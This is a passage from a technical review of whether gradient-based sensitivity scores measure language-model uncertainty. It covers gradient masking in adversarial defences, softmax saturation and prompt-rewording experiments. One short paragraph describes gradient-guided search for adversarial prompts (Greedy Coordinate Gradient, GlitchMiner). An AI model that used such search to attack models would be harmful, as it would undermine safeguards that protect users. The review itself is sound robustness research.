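where $x'$ ranges over all inputs whose numbers differ from those of $x$ by at most $e$. In the toy model, the steepest such point has $z = 0.65$ and a score of 0.789, so $p$ can't change by more than 0.079. We can even give a limit that holds everywhere. Since $p(1-p)$ is never above 0.25, no input to this model can have a score above 0.875. Mathematicians call the largest gradient norm over a region the *Lipschitz constant* of the function there, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains.

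According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to come with such guarantees, an ordinary trained network has some constant, but its value is unknown. Even if it were known, a single constant for all inputs would often be useless. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) notes that an ideal robust classifier is almost flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Those transitions determine the constant, even for an input far from all of them. The same shape is a problem for the sensitivity score, because an input just beside a transition can have as small a gradient as one in the middle of a flat region.

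Measuring the gradient at many nearby points and estimating its maximum from those, as a method called CLEVER does for image classifiers, can still make a fragile network look robust. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a simple example, in which each pixel value is rounded to one of 255 evenly spaced levels before it enters a fragile network. The network classifies images almost exactly as before and is about as easy to fool. But its output now changes only where a pixel value crosses from one level to the next, so the gradient is zero at practically every point we could sample.

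### Small gradients in fragile networks

Researchers call this *gradient masking*. The network is as easy to fool as ever, but its gradients no longer help anyone find the changes that fool it. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced the best-known case, defensive distillation. This method trains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network assigned, with all logits divided by a "temperature" of up to 100 before the softmax, then sets the temperature back to 1 for actual use. When the network was trained at temperature 100, the derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the pixels had an average size below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of 10,000 test photographs. On handwritten digits, the success rate of an attack fell from 96 percent to 0.45 percent.

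Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that training with the logits divided by 100 makes the network produce logits about 100 times as large. Once the division is removed, the softmax saturates and the gradients vanish. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again before differentiating, made two other small changes to the attack, and succeeded on 96.4 percent of the digits. The same attack succeeded on 86 percent for an ordinary network, so the defence gave no protection against it.

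Multiplying the toy model's weights by 10 reproduces the effect. The logit $z$ rises from 1 to 10 and $p$ from 0.731 to 0.99995, while the total score falls from 0.688 to 0.0016. Moving every number by 0.3 can now take $z$ from 10 to −0.5 and $p$ from 0.99995 to 0.38, although the straight-line estimate of the change in $p$ is at most 0.0005. The smallest step that makes the other answer more likely is still 0.286 per number, so the answer is no harder to overturn even though the score fell by a factor of more than 400.

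In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences newly published at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. Where a defence included a step such as rounding, they kept it in the forward pass but used a smooth approximation in the backward pass to recover useful gradients. They also listed five warning signs, such as random search finding harmful changes that gradient-based attacks miss. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a network can show none of these signs and still have masked gradients.

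Masking can occur unintentionally in a network with no defence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues included an ordinary, undefended network in their comparison. A moderately strong attack failed on only about 25 of 10,000 images. The L1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03 on those images and 3,021 on the rest. By this measure, the network looked a hundred thousand times as stable on the images where the attack failed, but a stronger attack fooled it on all of them.

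Training directly for good behaviour at one point can make the problem worse. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that some networks trained against attacks develop sharp local curvature around the training images. Attacks that take a single straight-line step then fail, although other small changes to the image would still fool the network. Training a language model to have low sensitivity scores would run the same risk and make the scores less useful as a test.

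### From a stable output to a model that knows

Suppose the first inference holds and the output really is stable. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* makes a careful case for connecting this to knowledge, and builds an uncertainty score called SemGrad on it. Let $p^*(y \mid x)$ be the true distribution of answers $y$ to a question $x$, as people would give them. If $x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$, then

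$$p^*(y \mid x) \approx p^*(y \mid x')$$

"What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" have the same answer. A model that has learned the true distribution of answers around this question should give nearly the same probabilities for both wordings. If its output changes sharply, it has epistemic uncertainty, because it has not learned the distribution there.

This argument has the advantage that it also applies to questions with more than one right answer. In the desert question, "camel" may deserve a probability of only 0.05, but that probability should stay about the same however the question is worded. A score based on stability might therefore distinguish "camel" from a guess, which a score based on probability can't do.

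The argument shows only that a model that has learned a fact is stable, and hence that an unstable model hasn't learned it. Reading a small score as confidence requires the converse, that a stable model has learned the fact. The paper says an uncertain model is expected to be unstable, but this is a further assumption that doesn't follow from the premise about paraphrases. It is somewhat plausible, because a model that lacks a fact may have to guess from superficial cues, which vary with the wording. But the model may also fall back on the same default answer every time, and one that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia can repeat this under every paraphrase.

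Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found some indirect evidence linking learning to small gradients. The loss gradients of their image classifiers differed sharply between training images and new ones, and they suggested that away from the training data the gradients may return to resembling those of an untrained network. If language models behave similarly, small gradients would mark familiar inputs. But they wouldn't show that an answer is correct, because an error can appear in the training data just as often as a fact.

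Even the direction of inference that the premise supports is weaker for slopes than for actual paraphrases, because a large gradient can come from an error too small to matter. Suppose a model's probability differs from the true one by $0.001 \sin(6283\,u)$, where $u$ is one of the numbers in an embedding. The model is never off by more than 0.001, so its answers are excellent, yet the error alone has a slope of up to 6.3.

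Small changes to input embeddings also don't correspond well to paraphrases. SemGrad needs vectors that lie close together when two questions mean the same thing. The SemGrad paper measured how much more similar a model's vectors are for paraphrases than for unrelated questions. In the lower layers the difference was close to zero, which suggests that these layers mainly represent wording. SemGrad therefore differentiates with respect to hidden states in the upper half of the model, at one token position, whereas the sensitivity score uses the input embeddings, at the very bottom. A different premise would be that a tiny change to the vector for "Australia" leaves the word recognisable, so the right answer stays the same. This is reasonable, but training text consists of whole tokens and doesn't directly determine what the output should be at the points between them.

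### When the answer should change

Replacing "Australia" with "Austria" changes the correct answer from Canberra to Vienna, so a model that knows both capitals must respond strongly to this one word. Suppose the probability of "Canberra" falls from 0.9 to nearly 0, and no number in the two words' embeddings differs by more than 0.05. Then the L1 norm of the gradient must reach at least about 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 somewhere on the straight line between the embeddings. The gradient can still be small at "Australia" itself, because the probability could be flat near both words and drop sharply between them. But if the gradient were small along the whole line, the model could not tell the two countries apart.

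*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that deep image classifiers react too strongly to irrelevant changes and fail to react to many changes that alter the correct answer. Making a network more stable can worsen the second problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to ignore small pixel changes were easier to fool with changes that alter what the image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) traces this to the use of numerical distance as a stand-in for similarity of meaning. Two images with similar pixel values can belong to different classes, so a network that is stable over a fixed distance will miss some changes that matter. Language models may have the same problem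 with "Australia" and "Austria" if the embeddings of the two words are close.

The extreme case is a model that ignores its input. If all four weights of the toy model are zero, then $z = 0$ and $p = 0.5$ for every input, and the sensitivity score is zero. This is the lowest possible score, even though the model is as uncertain as it can be between its two answers. If we add a constant of 3 to $z$, $p$ becomes 0.95 and the score is still zero. "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" notes that a constant function would be the ideal robust classifier if robustness had to hold for all inputs. A language model behaves almost this way when it gives a stock answer whatever the prompt contains. To tell a stock answer from one based on knowledge, we have to change the question so that the right answer changes, and check whether the output changes too.

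## How much of the score only repeats the output probability?

Multiplying the toy model's weights by 10 cut its sensitivity score by a factor of more than 400, although the answer was no harder to change. The softmax caused that drop, and it affects every score that uses a probability as its target. Part of the sensitivity score is therefore a function of the probability, which we already have from the forward pass, and only the rest can add information.

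### The factor from the softmax

A small rise in the answer's logit $z_k$ raises its probability $p_k$ at the rate $p_k(1-p_k)$. A small rise in a rival's logit $z_j$ lowers it at the rate $p_k p_j$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla p_k = p_k(1-p_k)\,\nabla z_k - \sum_{j \neq k} p_k\, p_j\, \nabla z_j$$

The rivals' probabilities add up to $1-p_k$, so we can rewrite this as

$$\nabla p_k = p_k \sum_{j \neq k} p_j\, \nabla (z_k - z_j)$$

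*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives an equivalent formula that compares the answer with each rival and gives more likely rivals more weight. In the earlier example, "Sydney" had a probability of 0.11 and "Melbourne" 0.04, so the comparison between "Canberra" and "Sydney" gets nearly three times as much weight as the one between "Canberra" and "Melbourne".

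The L1 norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the L1 norms, which gives a ceiling on the score:

$$\lVert \nabla p_k \rVert_1 \le p_k (1-p_k) \max_{j} \lVert \nabla (z_k - z_j) \rVert_1$$

The factor $p_k(1-p_k)$ is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5, 0.09 when it is 0.9 and 0.0099 when it is 0.99. If the logit differences are equally steep, the ceiling is about 25 times lower at 0.99 than at 0.5. Steeper differences can offset part of this drop. In the toy model with tenfold weights, the logit difference was ten times as steep, but $p(1-p)$ was more than 4,000 times smaller.

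We can also split the score exactly. Dividing the gradient by $p_k(1-p_k)$ gives the gradient of the *log-odds*, $\log \frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$, so

$$\lVert \nabla p_k \rVert_1 = p_k(1-p_k) \times \Big\lVert \nabla \log \frac{p_k}{1-p_k} \Big\rVert_1$$

The forward pass already gives $p_k(1-p_k)$, so the backward pass adds only the log-odds gradient. This gradient is an average of the gradients of the logit differences, weighted by the probabilities of the competing outputs. If its norm were the same for every prompt, the sensitivity score would carry no information beyond the probability.

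The factor that repeats the output probability falls as confidence rises only when the answer's probability is above one half. It is 0.0475 when the probability is 0.95 and also when it is 0.05. When a question has many acceptable answers, as the desert question does, the model's top token can easily have a probability of 0.05. A small score may therefore mean either that one answer dominates or that the probability is spread over many answers.

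### Three targets, three readings

Adding a constant to the toy model's logit changes the answer's probability but not how the logit depends on the embeddings. Constants of 0, 4 and −6 give $z = 1$, $5$ and $-5$. The last three columns show the L1 norm of the gradient over both tokens for different targets.

| $z$ | $p$ | Probability | Log-probability | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.94 | 3.5 |
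| 5 | 0.993 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 3.5 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 3.48 | 3.5 |

The probability gradient measures absolute change. Raising the first number of token 1 by 0.01 adds about 0.00013 to $p$, both at $z = 5$ and at $z = -5$. The log-probability gradient measures proportional change. The same 0.00013 is a rise of 2 percent when $p$ is 0.007 but only about 0.01 percent when $p$ is 0.993. To get the log-probability gradient, we divide the probability gradient by $p_k$:

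$$\nabla \log p_k = \sum_{j \neq k} p_j\, \nabla (z_k - z_j)$$

Using the log-probability as the target removes the saturation near 0 but not near 1, where the remaining factor of $1-p_k$ vanishes. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying inputs that combine several kinds of data, differentiates the logit of the predicted class instead, because with the log-probability, parts of the input that had made the model confident could get scores close to zero.

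The logit gradient is 3.5 in all three rows. It measures how strongly a change in the embeddings can shift the balance between the two answers, but not the current balance. A model that is almost sure can therefore get the same value as one that is close to undecided. This target avoids repeating the probability because it leaves out confidence.

The toy model's $z$ is a difference between two logits. A single logit from a real model has a further problem, which Lerma and Lucas and *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) both describe. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change the logit gradients arbitrarily. Suppose the rival's logit in the toy model is always 0, and we add ten times the first number of $x_1$ to both logits. The gradient of the answer's logit goes from (2,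 −1, 0.5, 0) to (12, −1, 0.5, 0), and its L1 norm rises from 3.5 to 13.5. The log-odds gradient avoids this problem, as does Yin and Neubig's contrastive score with logits as the output, because the added function cancels.

Bastings and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet measured the effect of choosing probabilities or logits. Lerma and Lucas later ran preliminary tests with image classifiers. Switching from probabilities to log-probabilities made little visible difference to the saliency maps, except with a method that combines gradients from a series of different inputs. This is because, for a single input, the two gradients differ only by the constant factor $1/p_k$, which makes a map brighter or darker without changing its pattern. But a measure of uncertainty has to compare different prompts, and $1/p_k$ varies between prompts, so the choice of target can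 greatly affect the measure even when it hardly changes the saliency maps.

### Long answers get tiny scores

For a whole answer with probability $P$, the gradient of $P$ is $P$ times the gradient of $\log P$, as we saw earlier. The gradient of $\log P$ is the sum of the gradients of the token log-probabilities, so

$$\nabla P = P \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th answer token. The sum can grow in proportion to the length $T$, but $P$ shrinks exponentially.

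Suppose every answer token has a probability of 0.9 and the same log-odds gradient, with an L1 norm of 1. Each token then adds 0.1 to the norm of the log-probability gradient. For an answer of 5 tokens, $P$ is 0.59 and the score is $0.59 \times 0.5 = 0.30$. For an answer of 50 tokens, $P$ is 0.005 and the score is 0.026. The longer answer is far less probable, yet its score is eleven times smaller, which would usually be read as greater confidence. In this example, the score rises with length up to about 9 tokens, then falls.

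In Sible and Chiang's translation scores, all the source words in a sentence share the factor $P$, so it doesn't change their ranking. Using a single cut-off for all sentences is riskier because it would tend to flag fewer words in sentences with long translations.

Practitioners usually work with log-probabilities, partly to avoid numerical problems. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which estimates uncertainty from repeated samples, gives this reason for using them. Taking the logarithm also removes the factor $P$ from a gradient score, but the score then grows with output length instead of shrinking. In the example, the score based on $\log P$ is 0.5 for 5 tokens and 5 for 50 tokens. Dividing $\log P$ by the number of tokens before differentiating gives 0.1 in both cases.

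These log-probability scores can still repeat the output probability. For a confident token, $1-p_t$ is close to $-\log p_t$ (0.100 and 0.105 when $p_t = 0.9$). The values of 0.5 and 5 are therefore nearly equal to $-\log P$, which is 0.53 for the short answer and 5.3 for the long one. If the log-odds gradients differ little between tokens, the backward pass only approximates $-\log P$, the standard uncertainty score, which we can already compute from the forward pass.

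*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* differentiates the mean of the token probabilities with respect to the model's weights. It does not use the joint probability $P$ because the scale of $P$ depends exponentially on length. Using the mean removes the factor $P$, but each token's gradient keeps a factor of $p_t(1-p_t)$, so tokens predicted with high confidence still contribute almost nothing.

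### What would show added information?

A good AUROC for the sensitivity score does not show that the gradient adds information beyond the output probability $p$. If all the answers in a test have probabilities above 0.5 and the log-odds gradient is the same size for all of them, the score ranks the answers exactly as $1-p$ does. The two then have the same AUROC, and even a value of 0.80 would come entirely from the output probability.

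To test whether the score adds information beyond the output probability, we can compare answers with nearly equal probability. We sort the answers into narrow probability bands, such as 0.80 to 0.82, and check whether wrong answers have higher scores than right ones within each band. We can also use the probability to predict errors in two regressions, one without the score and one with it. If the score adds information, the second should predict errors better on new questions. Both regressions have to allow for a curved relationship between probability and error, because otherwise the score could improve the predictions just by supplying the curve $p(1-p)$. They should also include a measure of how the remaining probability is spread over the alternatives, because the log-odds gradient depends on that too.

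*An Isotropic Approach* comes close to such a test, although it uses parameter gradients. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the mean of $p_t(1-p_t)$ over the answer tokens predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.60, averaged over four language models. The squared gradient norm alone reached 0.55, and the two together reached 0.63, a statistically significant gain over 0.60 ($p = 0.018$). On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the corresponding values were 0.60, 0.52 and 0.61, and the gain was not significant. The gradient alone did worse than the probabilities on both benchmarks even though it contains a $p_t(1-p_t)$ factor for each token, so the other part of the gradient seems to have obscured that information.

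*Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* reports a similar pattern for a classifier of handwritten digits. Several measures of parameter gradients were as good at separating correct from incorrect predictions as the entropy of the output, a standard measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Combining them with entropy helped on images unlike the training data, such as letters.

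*Grad Detect* (2026) analyses parameter gradients layer by layer to find hallucinations (here, incorrect responses) and beats confidence-based methods by 3 to 8 percentage points. This suggests that the gradients contain information those methods lack. But without a comparison at equal probability, we can't tell whether that information came from the gradient's log-odds part or from details of the output distribution that a single confidence value leaves out.

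### A gradient score without gradients

*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) examined this problem in image classifiers. It studied out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. The AUROC here is the chance that a score correctly ranks an unfamiliar image against a familiar one, so it doesn't measure how well the score detects wrong answers.

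The leading method was GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021). It measures how far the class probabilities are from a uniform distribution, differentiates that distance with respect to the weights of the last layer, and takes the L1 norm. Each of these weights multiplies one number of the last hidden state $h$ and adds the result to one logit. Its derivative is therefore that number times the derivative with respect to the logit, which is $p_k - 1/C$ for $C$ classes. Adding up the absolute values gives a product:

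$$S_{\text{GradNorm}} = \lVert h \rVert_1 \times \sum_{k=1}^{C} \Big| p_k - \frac{1}{C} \Big|$$

Both factors come from the forward pass, so computing the score doesn't require a backward pass. Igoe and colleagues also built a score called ExGrad, which averages the gradient norm of $\log p_k$ over the classes, weighted by the model's probabilities. It equals $2\lVert h \rVert_1 \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, which contains the same factor as the sensitivity score.

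They tested the products and the output factors separately. The small-image column averages results over six pairings of three image collections, two of digits and one of everyday objects. The ImageNet column averages results over four sets of unfamiliar images, using a network trained on photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Score | Small images | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.864 |
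| GradNorm's output factor alone | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| ExGrad | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| ExGrad's output factor alone | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| $\lVert h \rVert_1$ times energy | 0.896 | 0.879 |

Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. On the small images, the two output factors outperformed all seven gradient scores, though by less than the typical variation between pairings. Differentiating with respect to the weights of every layer instead of just the last changed the average AUROC by at most 0.025, and often lowered it. On ImageNet, the size of the hidden state added information to GradNorm's output factor, but the best score in the table uses that size without computing a gradient.

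ExGrad did much worse than its own output factor on ImageNet. One likely reason is that familiar images tend to have a large $\lVert h \rVert_1$ but a small $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, so the two factors partly cancel when multiplied. This can't be the whole explanation, because reversing the output factor so that both changed in the same direction only raised the AUROC to 0.748. Any score that multiplies a measure of confidence by something else could have the same problem.

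Igoe and colleagues conclude that everything these methods use from the gradients is easier to get in other ways, though gradients might still contain useful information. Their argument is weaker for the sensitivity score. The gradient of a logit with respect to the last layer's weights is $h$, but its gradient with respect to the input embeddings depends on all the layers in between, and we can't get it from the forward pass. The factor $p_k(1-p_k)$ is redundant in both cases, but the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the embeddings could still add information.

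### How far can the last hidden state move?

*Beyond Confidence*, which Liu, Wang and colleagues published in 2026 as *How Stable is the Next Token?*, applies a similar analysis to a language model. Its *token constraint bound* estimates how far the last hidden state $h$ can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$.

The logit of token $i$ is $w_i \cdot h$, where $w_i$ is the token's row in the output matrix, so the gradient of the logit with respect to $h$ is simply $w_i$. The softmax formula then gives $\nabla_h\, p_i = p_i (w_i - \mu)$, where $\mu = \sum_j p_j w_j$ is the average row, weighted by probability. Adding the squares over all tokens and taking the square root gives the size of the whole set of derivatives, and the bound is the tolerance divided by that size:

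$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\, \lVert w_i - \mu \rVert_2^2}}$$

A large $\delta$ means a stable prediction. With only two possible tokens, the formula reduces to

$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{2}\; p(1-p)\, \lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert_2}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is now in the denominator. If $\epsilon = 1$ and the two rows are a distance of 1 apart, $\delta$ is 7.9 for $p = 0.9$ and 71 for $p = 0.99$. Most of the apparent gain in stability again comes from saturation. The formula is also a linear approximation, and the experiments set $\epsilon$ to 1, which is large because two probability distributions can differ by at most about 1.41 on this scale. $\delta$ is therefore safer to read as an inverse gradient norm than as a distance within which the prediction is guaranteed to hold.

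The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One experiment changed the rows $w_i$ while keeping $h$ and all the probabilities fixed. Moving the ten strongest rivals' rows halfway towards the top token's row should raise $\delta$, and moving them away should lower it. Both happened for 90 percent of the prompts. This shows that $\delta$ can differ at equal probability, which the formula already implies. But the altered rows did not come from training, so the test doesn't show how much $\delta$ varies at equal probability in an unaltered model, or whether that variation predicts anything.

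In the unaltered model, the bound largely followed the probabilities. The paper measures how flat a distribution is by its effective vocabulary size, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 1 when one token has all the probability and 10 when ten tokens share it equally. Across 309 varied prompts, the correlation between this number and $\delta$ was 0.95, so predictions appeared more stable when the distribution was flatter. The sensitivity score has the same ambiguity, since a small gradient can come from one dominant token or from many tokens that each have a small probability.

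In a separate set of 360 prompts that produced confident predictions, the correlation with effective vocabulary size fell to 0.08, while the correlation with the gap between the two highest logits was 0.62. The arrangement of the rows could therefore explain more of the variation in this set, but probably less than the 0.62 suggests. This is because $\delta$ grows roughly exponentially with the gap when the model is confident, and an ordinary correlation understates a curved relationship.

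The paper also reports results for eight versions of a prompt for one arithmetic problem. The bound ranged from 8 to about 49,000, and the effective vocabulary size from 1.54 to 1.00. Sorting the versions by either number gives the same order except for one neighbouring pair, so even these large differences in apparent stability mostly reflect how close the top probability was to 1.

The best evidence that the bound adds information beyond the output probability comes from an experiment on choosing prompts. Prompts chosen because the model gave the correct answer a high probability had an accuracy of 0.70, which fell to 0.40 in the worst case after small changes such as paraphrasing the question or reordering the examples. Prompts chosen for both accuracy and a large $\delta$ had an accuracy of 0.72 and a worst case of 0.65, even though the model gave the correct answer a lower average probability.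 However, the second group was selected partly for accuracy and the first was not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of $\delta$. A fairer test would select both groups for accuracy and match them on probability, so that they differ only in $\delta$.

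## Does the gradient predict what happens when a prompt is reworded?

A small gradient limits how much the output can change when the embeddings move by tiny amounts. Rewording a prompt replaces whole tokens, so we need experiments with real text to test whether the gradient predicts the result. Two studies come closest to this, though neither used the sensitivity score. Lu and colleagues computed the L1 norm of a logit's gradient with respect to the input embeddings. Liu and Chu computed the L2 norm of a log-probability's gradient with respect to hidden states.

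### A swapped token is a long step

The embeddings of real tokens are isolated points, and rewording a prompt means jumping from one to another. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) studied what models do with inputs that no text can produce. A vector partway between two token embeddings had a meaning for the models that differed from both tokens. In another experiment, the prompt repeated "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As these four tokens received less weight in the attention calculation, Llama 3's answer moved from 4 through 3 and 2 to 1. Over 200 such counting tasks, the models gave 190 percent more distinct answers than if they had stuck to one count. The models therefore behave in an orderly way between tokens, but the gradients there need not match how the output changes when one word replaces another.

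We can still use the gradient to estimate the effect of a particular swap. If a token's embedding changes from $e$ to $e'$, the straight-line estimate of the change in the output is

$$g \cdot (e' - e)$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to that token. In the toy model, $g$ for token 1 is (0.393, −0.197). For the earlier swap that lowered the probability by 0.46, the estimate is a fall of 0.39. For the swap whose two effects cancelled, the estimate is zero, which is correct. Unlike the norm, the estimate can therefore tell the harmful swap from the harmless one. Saturation can still make it far too small, as it did in the toy model with tenfold weights.

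Programs that search for adversarial prompts apply the same estimate to the whole vocabulary at once. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts from a random prompt and swaps tokens one at a time. *ADAPT* (2026) states the assumption that the gradient predicts how a swap will change the loss. This only has to be roughly true, because the program uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist and then runs the model on candidates from it. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make a model malfunction, considers only replacements close to the current token, where a straight-line estimate is most accurate.

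Few tokens have such close neighbours. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured L2 distances between token embeddings. Pairs such as "hi" with and without a leading space were often close together, as were some punctuation marks and special tokens. Swapping tokens within these groups should barely affect the output, but only a small fraction of possible swaps are this harmless.

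They also derived a rough guarantee for a model with a little random noise added to its weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found that at least 90 percent of responses on a safety test stayed safe with noise of standard deviation 0.003. With these values, the share of safe responses guaranteed by their formula falls below one half once the embeddings have moved a total L2 distance of about 0.004. The model may well stay safe over longer distances, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

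*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) avoids the problem by replacing a token with its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. It samples several outputs for each version of the prompt, then tests whether outputs from the original and changed prompts differ more than repeated outputs from the original do. This measures the effect of a change that a user could actually make, but it takes many runs per token.

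### Counting how often predictions change

Lu and colleagues altered parts of each input text and recorded the model's prediction for every version. With $n$ altered versions and the original, they defined sensitivity as

$$s = 1 - \frac{f}{n+1}$$

where $f$ is the number of predictions that agree with the most common one. If seven of ten predictions are the same, $s$ is 0.3. They used five tasks: judging grammar (CoLA), judging sentiment (SST2), two tests of whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI and RTE), and commonsense multiple-choice questions (CSQA). The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-JT, two versions of Llama 2 and two of Flan-T5. The prompts ranged from a bare input to ones with instructions, worked reasoning or even the correct answer.

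The correlation between accuracy and sensitivity was −0.88, so prompts that made predictions more stable also tended to make them more accurate. Each data point is one model with one type of prompt, averaged over the tasks. A correlation between averages doesn't show which individual answers are wrong. Suppose one prompt has an accuracy of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.1, and another has 0.5 and 0.4. These averages have a perfect negative correlation, even if wrong answers are exactly as stable as right ones under each prompt.

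The correlation also depended on how the models chose their answers. It was −0.88 when they sampled at random from the most probable tokens, but only −0.55 when they always gave their most probable answer. Sampling can change a model's prediction even when the input stays the same, so part of the stronger correlation probably reflects how evenly the probability was spread over the labels, which we can read from the forward pass.

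Some of the sensitivity may also reflect whether the model understood the task. On MultiNLI, average accuracy was 0.13 with the bare input, well below the 0.33 expected from guessing among three labels. Adding an instruction raised accuracy to 0.46 and lowered sensitivity from 0.45 to 0.31. But accuracy and sensitivity didn't always move in opposite directions. Worked reasoning raised average accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73, while sensitivity rose from 0.23 to 0.27. On a set of arithmetic word problems, worked reasoning raised the accuracy of the larger Llama 2 model from 0.06 to 0.26 and left sensitivity almost unchanged at about 0.6.

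The altered texts were not paraphrases either, because the method replaced some of the words without requiring the meaning to stay the same. For example, it changed "What do animals do when an enemy is approaching?" to "What is an enemy of HTML?" The researchers checked 223 altered texts for the first 50 questions in the commonsense dataset, their noisiest, and judged 44 to be noisy. When an alteration changes the correct answer, a good model should change its prediction, but $s$ counts that change as instability.

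### Did larger gradients go with more changes?

Lu and colleagues then compared these measurements with their gradient scores, which they averaged separately over the altered text and the rest of the prompt, such as the instructions. The scores were higher for the rest of the prompt. The bigger this gap was, the less often predictions changed, with a correlation of −0.76. Their explanation is that the output depended less on the altered tokens.

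This correlation comes from only 15 averages, covering five tasks and three types of prompt, all for GPT-JT. One prompt type contained the correct answer, which makes a stable prediction easy. Without that prompt type, ten averages remain and the correlation is −0.57, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.083$).

The gap also depends heavily on the instruction tokens, which stayed the same. A more direct test compares the size of the altered tokens' gradients with how often predictions changed. In the published averages, the correlation between the two is −0.53 for all 15 cases and −0.25 without the prompts that contain the answer. If larger gradients meant less stable predictions, both values should be positive.

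The table compares prompts that ask a question with prompts that give the answer instead. The gradient scores are averages for the altered text, in thousandths.

| Task | Gradient score, question | Gradient score, answer given | Sensitivity, question | Sensitivity, answer given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoLA | 4.17 | 7.65 | 30% | 0% |
| CSQA | 2.68 | 2.25 | 49% | 0% |
| MultiNLI | 3.10 | 3.61 | 44% | 3% |
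| RTE | 1.95 | 3.22 | 31% | 0.4% |
| SST2 | 3.09 | 4.99 | 28% | 0.3% |

In four of the five tasks, giving the model the answer raised the gradient score of the altered text, even though predictions almost stopped changing. This can happen because whether an answer flips depends on both the gradient and the answer's lead over its rivals, and the gradient of a logit doesn't show that lead. In the toy model, where the answer leads by $z = 1$, overturning it takes a step of 0.286 in each number. With the same gradient and a lead of 5, it would take a step of 1.43.

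These averages don't rule out that the sensitivity score would do better. Its target is a probability, so saturation would probably have lowered the score when the answer was in the prompt. But the output probability would have shown the same thing without a backward pass.

### Choosing the answer that changes least

Lu and colleagues also used sensitivity to choose answers. Ordinary greedy decoding picks the most probable token. Their *sensitivity-aware decoding* subtracts a penalty for instability and picks the token $y$ with the highest value of

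$$\alpha\, P(y \mid x) - (1-\alpha)\, s_y$$

where $s_y$ is the variance of the token's logit over altered versions of the input, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Suppose answer A has a probability of 0.5 and a variance of 0.3, and answer B has 0.4 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.15, so the method chooses B.

Estimating the variance took five runs of the model, so decoding required about five times as much compute. The method uses no gradients. A gradient norm could replace the variance and save time only if it predicted the variance.

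The study compared the two decoding methods in 75 combinations of model, task and prompt. For the new method it used the best result over several values of $\alpha$, and picking $\alpha$ after seeing the results makes the method look better than it would in use. Even so, accuracy was higher than with greedy decoding in only 25 combinations, equal in 6 and lower in 44, so making answers more stable evidently does not always make them more accurate. For the larger Flan-T5 model with either of the two prompts that contained a question, accuracy was lower on every task, by as much as 10 percentage points. Nearly half of the gains came from the bare prompt, often at very low accuracy. On RTE, for example, GPT-JT improved from 31 to 38 percent, although guessing between the two labels would give 50.

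### Gradient times distance

Liu and Chu included the size of the change. As explained earlier, the straight-line approximation limits the change in an answer's log-probability to the L2 norm of its gradient times the distance between the hidden states of the two prompts:

$$|\Delta \log p| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log p \rVert_2 \times \lVert \Delta h \rVert_2$$

The experiments covered 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. They used 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put each question into 12 templates with the same meaning, such as "Please answer the following question". The target was the log-probability of the correct option, but a user doesn't know which option is correct. The bound looked similar for an incorrect option, so the model's own choice might be a workable substitute.

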